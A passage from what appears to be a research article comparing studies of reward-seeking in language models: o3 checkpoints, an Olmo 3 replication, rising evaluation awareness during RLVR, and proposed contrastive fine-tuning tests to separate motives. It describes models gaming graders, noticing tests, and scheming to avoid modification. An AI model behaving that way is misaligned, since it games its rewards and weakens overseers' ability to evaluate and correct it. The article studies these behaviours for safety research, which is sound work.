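| Olmo 3 | Before and after RLVR | No effect |

The studies differ in ways that could matter. Olmo 3 comes in versions with 7 and 32 billion weights. OpenAI has not published the size of o3, but its RL run helped develop a leading commercial model and probably used far more compute and a wider range of environments. If variety favours reward-seeking, Olmo 3's training environments may not have been varied enough to produce it. Size alone does not explain the results, since Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights and changed much less than the much smaller gpt-oss-120b.

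The copies were also trained differently. Højmark and colleagues changed all the weights of the o3 checkpoints, whereas the Olmo replication used adapters. Using adapters does not by itself prevent a large effect, because gpt-oss-120b showed one in copies trained that way. But Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find documents and settings that worked, and they warn that a null result on a new model may mean only that the invented beliefs did not influence its behaviour. The negative result would be stronger if researchers first trained Olmo 3 to please its grader and showed that the method detects this.

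Further RLVR did make Olmo 3 more likely to mention that it might be in an evaluation. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compares a 32-billion-weight version with its successor, which had the same earlier training and the same RL data but about three more weeks of RLVR. The successor mentioned this possibility roughly twice as often. A model can detect a test without aiming for what it rewards, so this result is compatible with the failed replication. Together, the results suggest that RL can widen the grader gap but doesn't always. The evidence that it does in ordinary capabilities training, without deliberate rewards for hacking, still comes from a single run.

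### Reward as an end or as a means

The contrastive test gives better evidence about motive than a high score does, because it separates what the grader rewards from what the developer intends. In the late o3 checkpoint, beliefs about the grader caused large changes in behaviour, at least on these tasks and after this fine-tuning. Højmark and colleagues count this as reward-seeking whether the model values approval for its own sake or uses it to protect another goal. A schemer in Carlsmith's sense would respond to the documents like a model that only sought a high score, as long as it expected the grader's verdict to affect its future.

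There are other candidates besides these two. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that involves no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. It argues the same of other aims closely tied to success in training, such as wanting to be selected by developers for deployment. Most of these aims would also make a model attend to graders.

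Experiments on models' internal representations have not yet settled how deep the tendency goes. A reader commenting on *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* quotes experiments from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Suppressing the internal representation of a grader lowered the reward that the model earned in training environments, so the representation influenced behaviour. But the changes were mostly superficial, such as fewer of the stylistic habits that graders encourage, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour.

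The contrastive method could in principle separate some of the remaining motives. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on documents stating that a grader's scores are used in further training, and another on documents stating that nobody uses the scores. A model that values the score itself should try equally hard in both cases, whereas one that seeks reward only to avoid modification should try less hard when the scores go unused. A model that wants to do the task would also try equally hard in both cases, so distinguishing it from one that values the score would require tasks on which the grader and the developer disagree.
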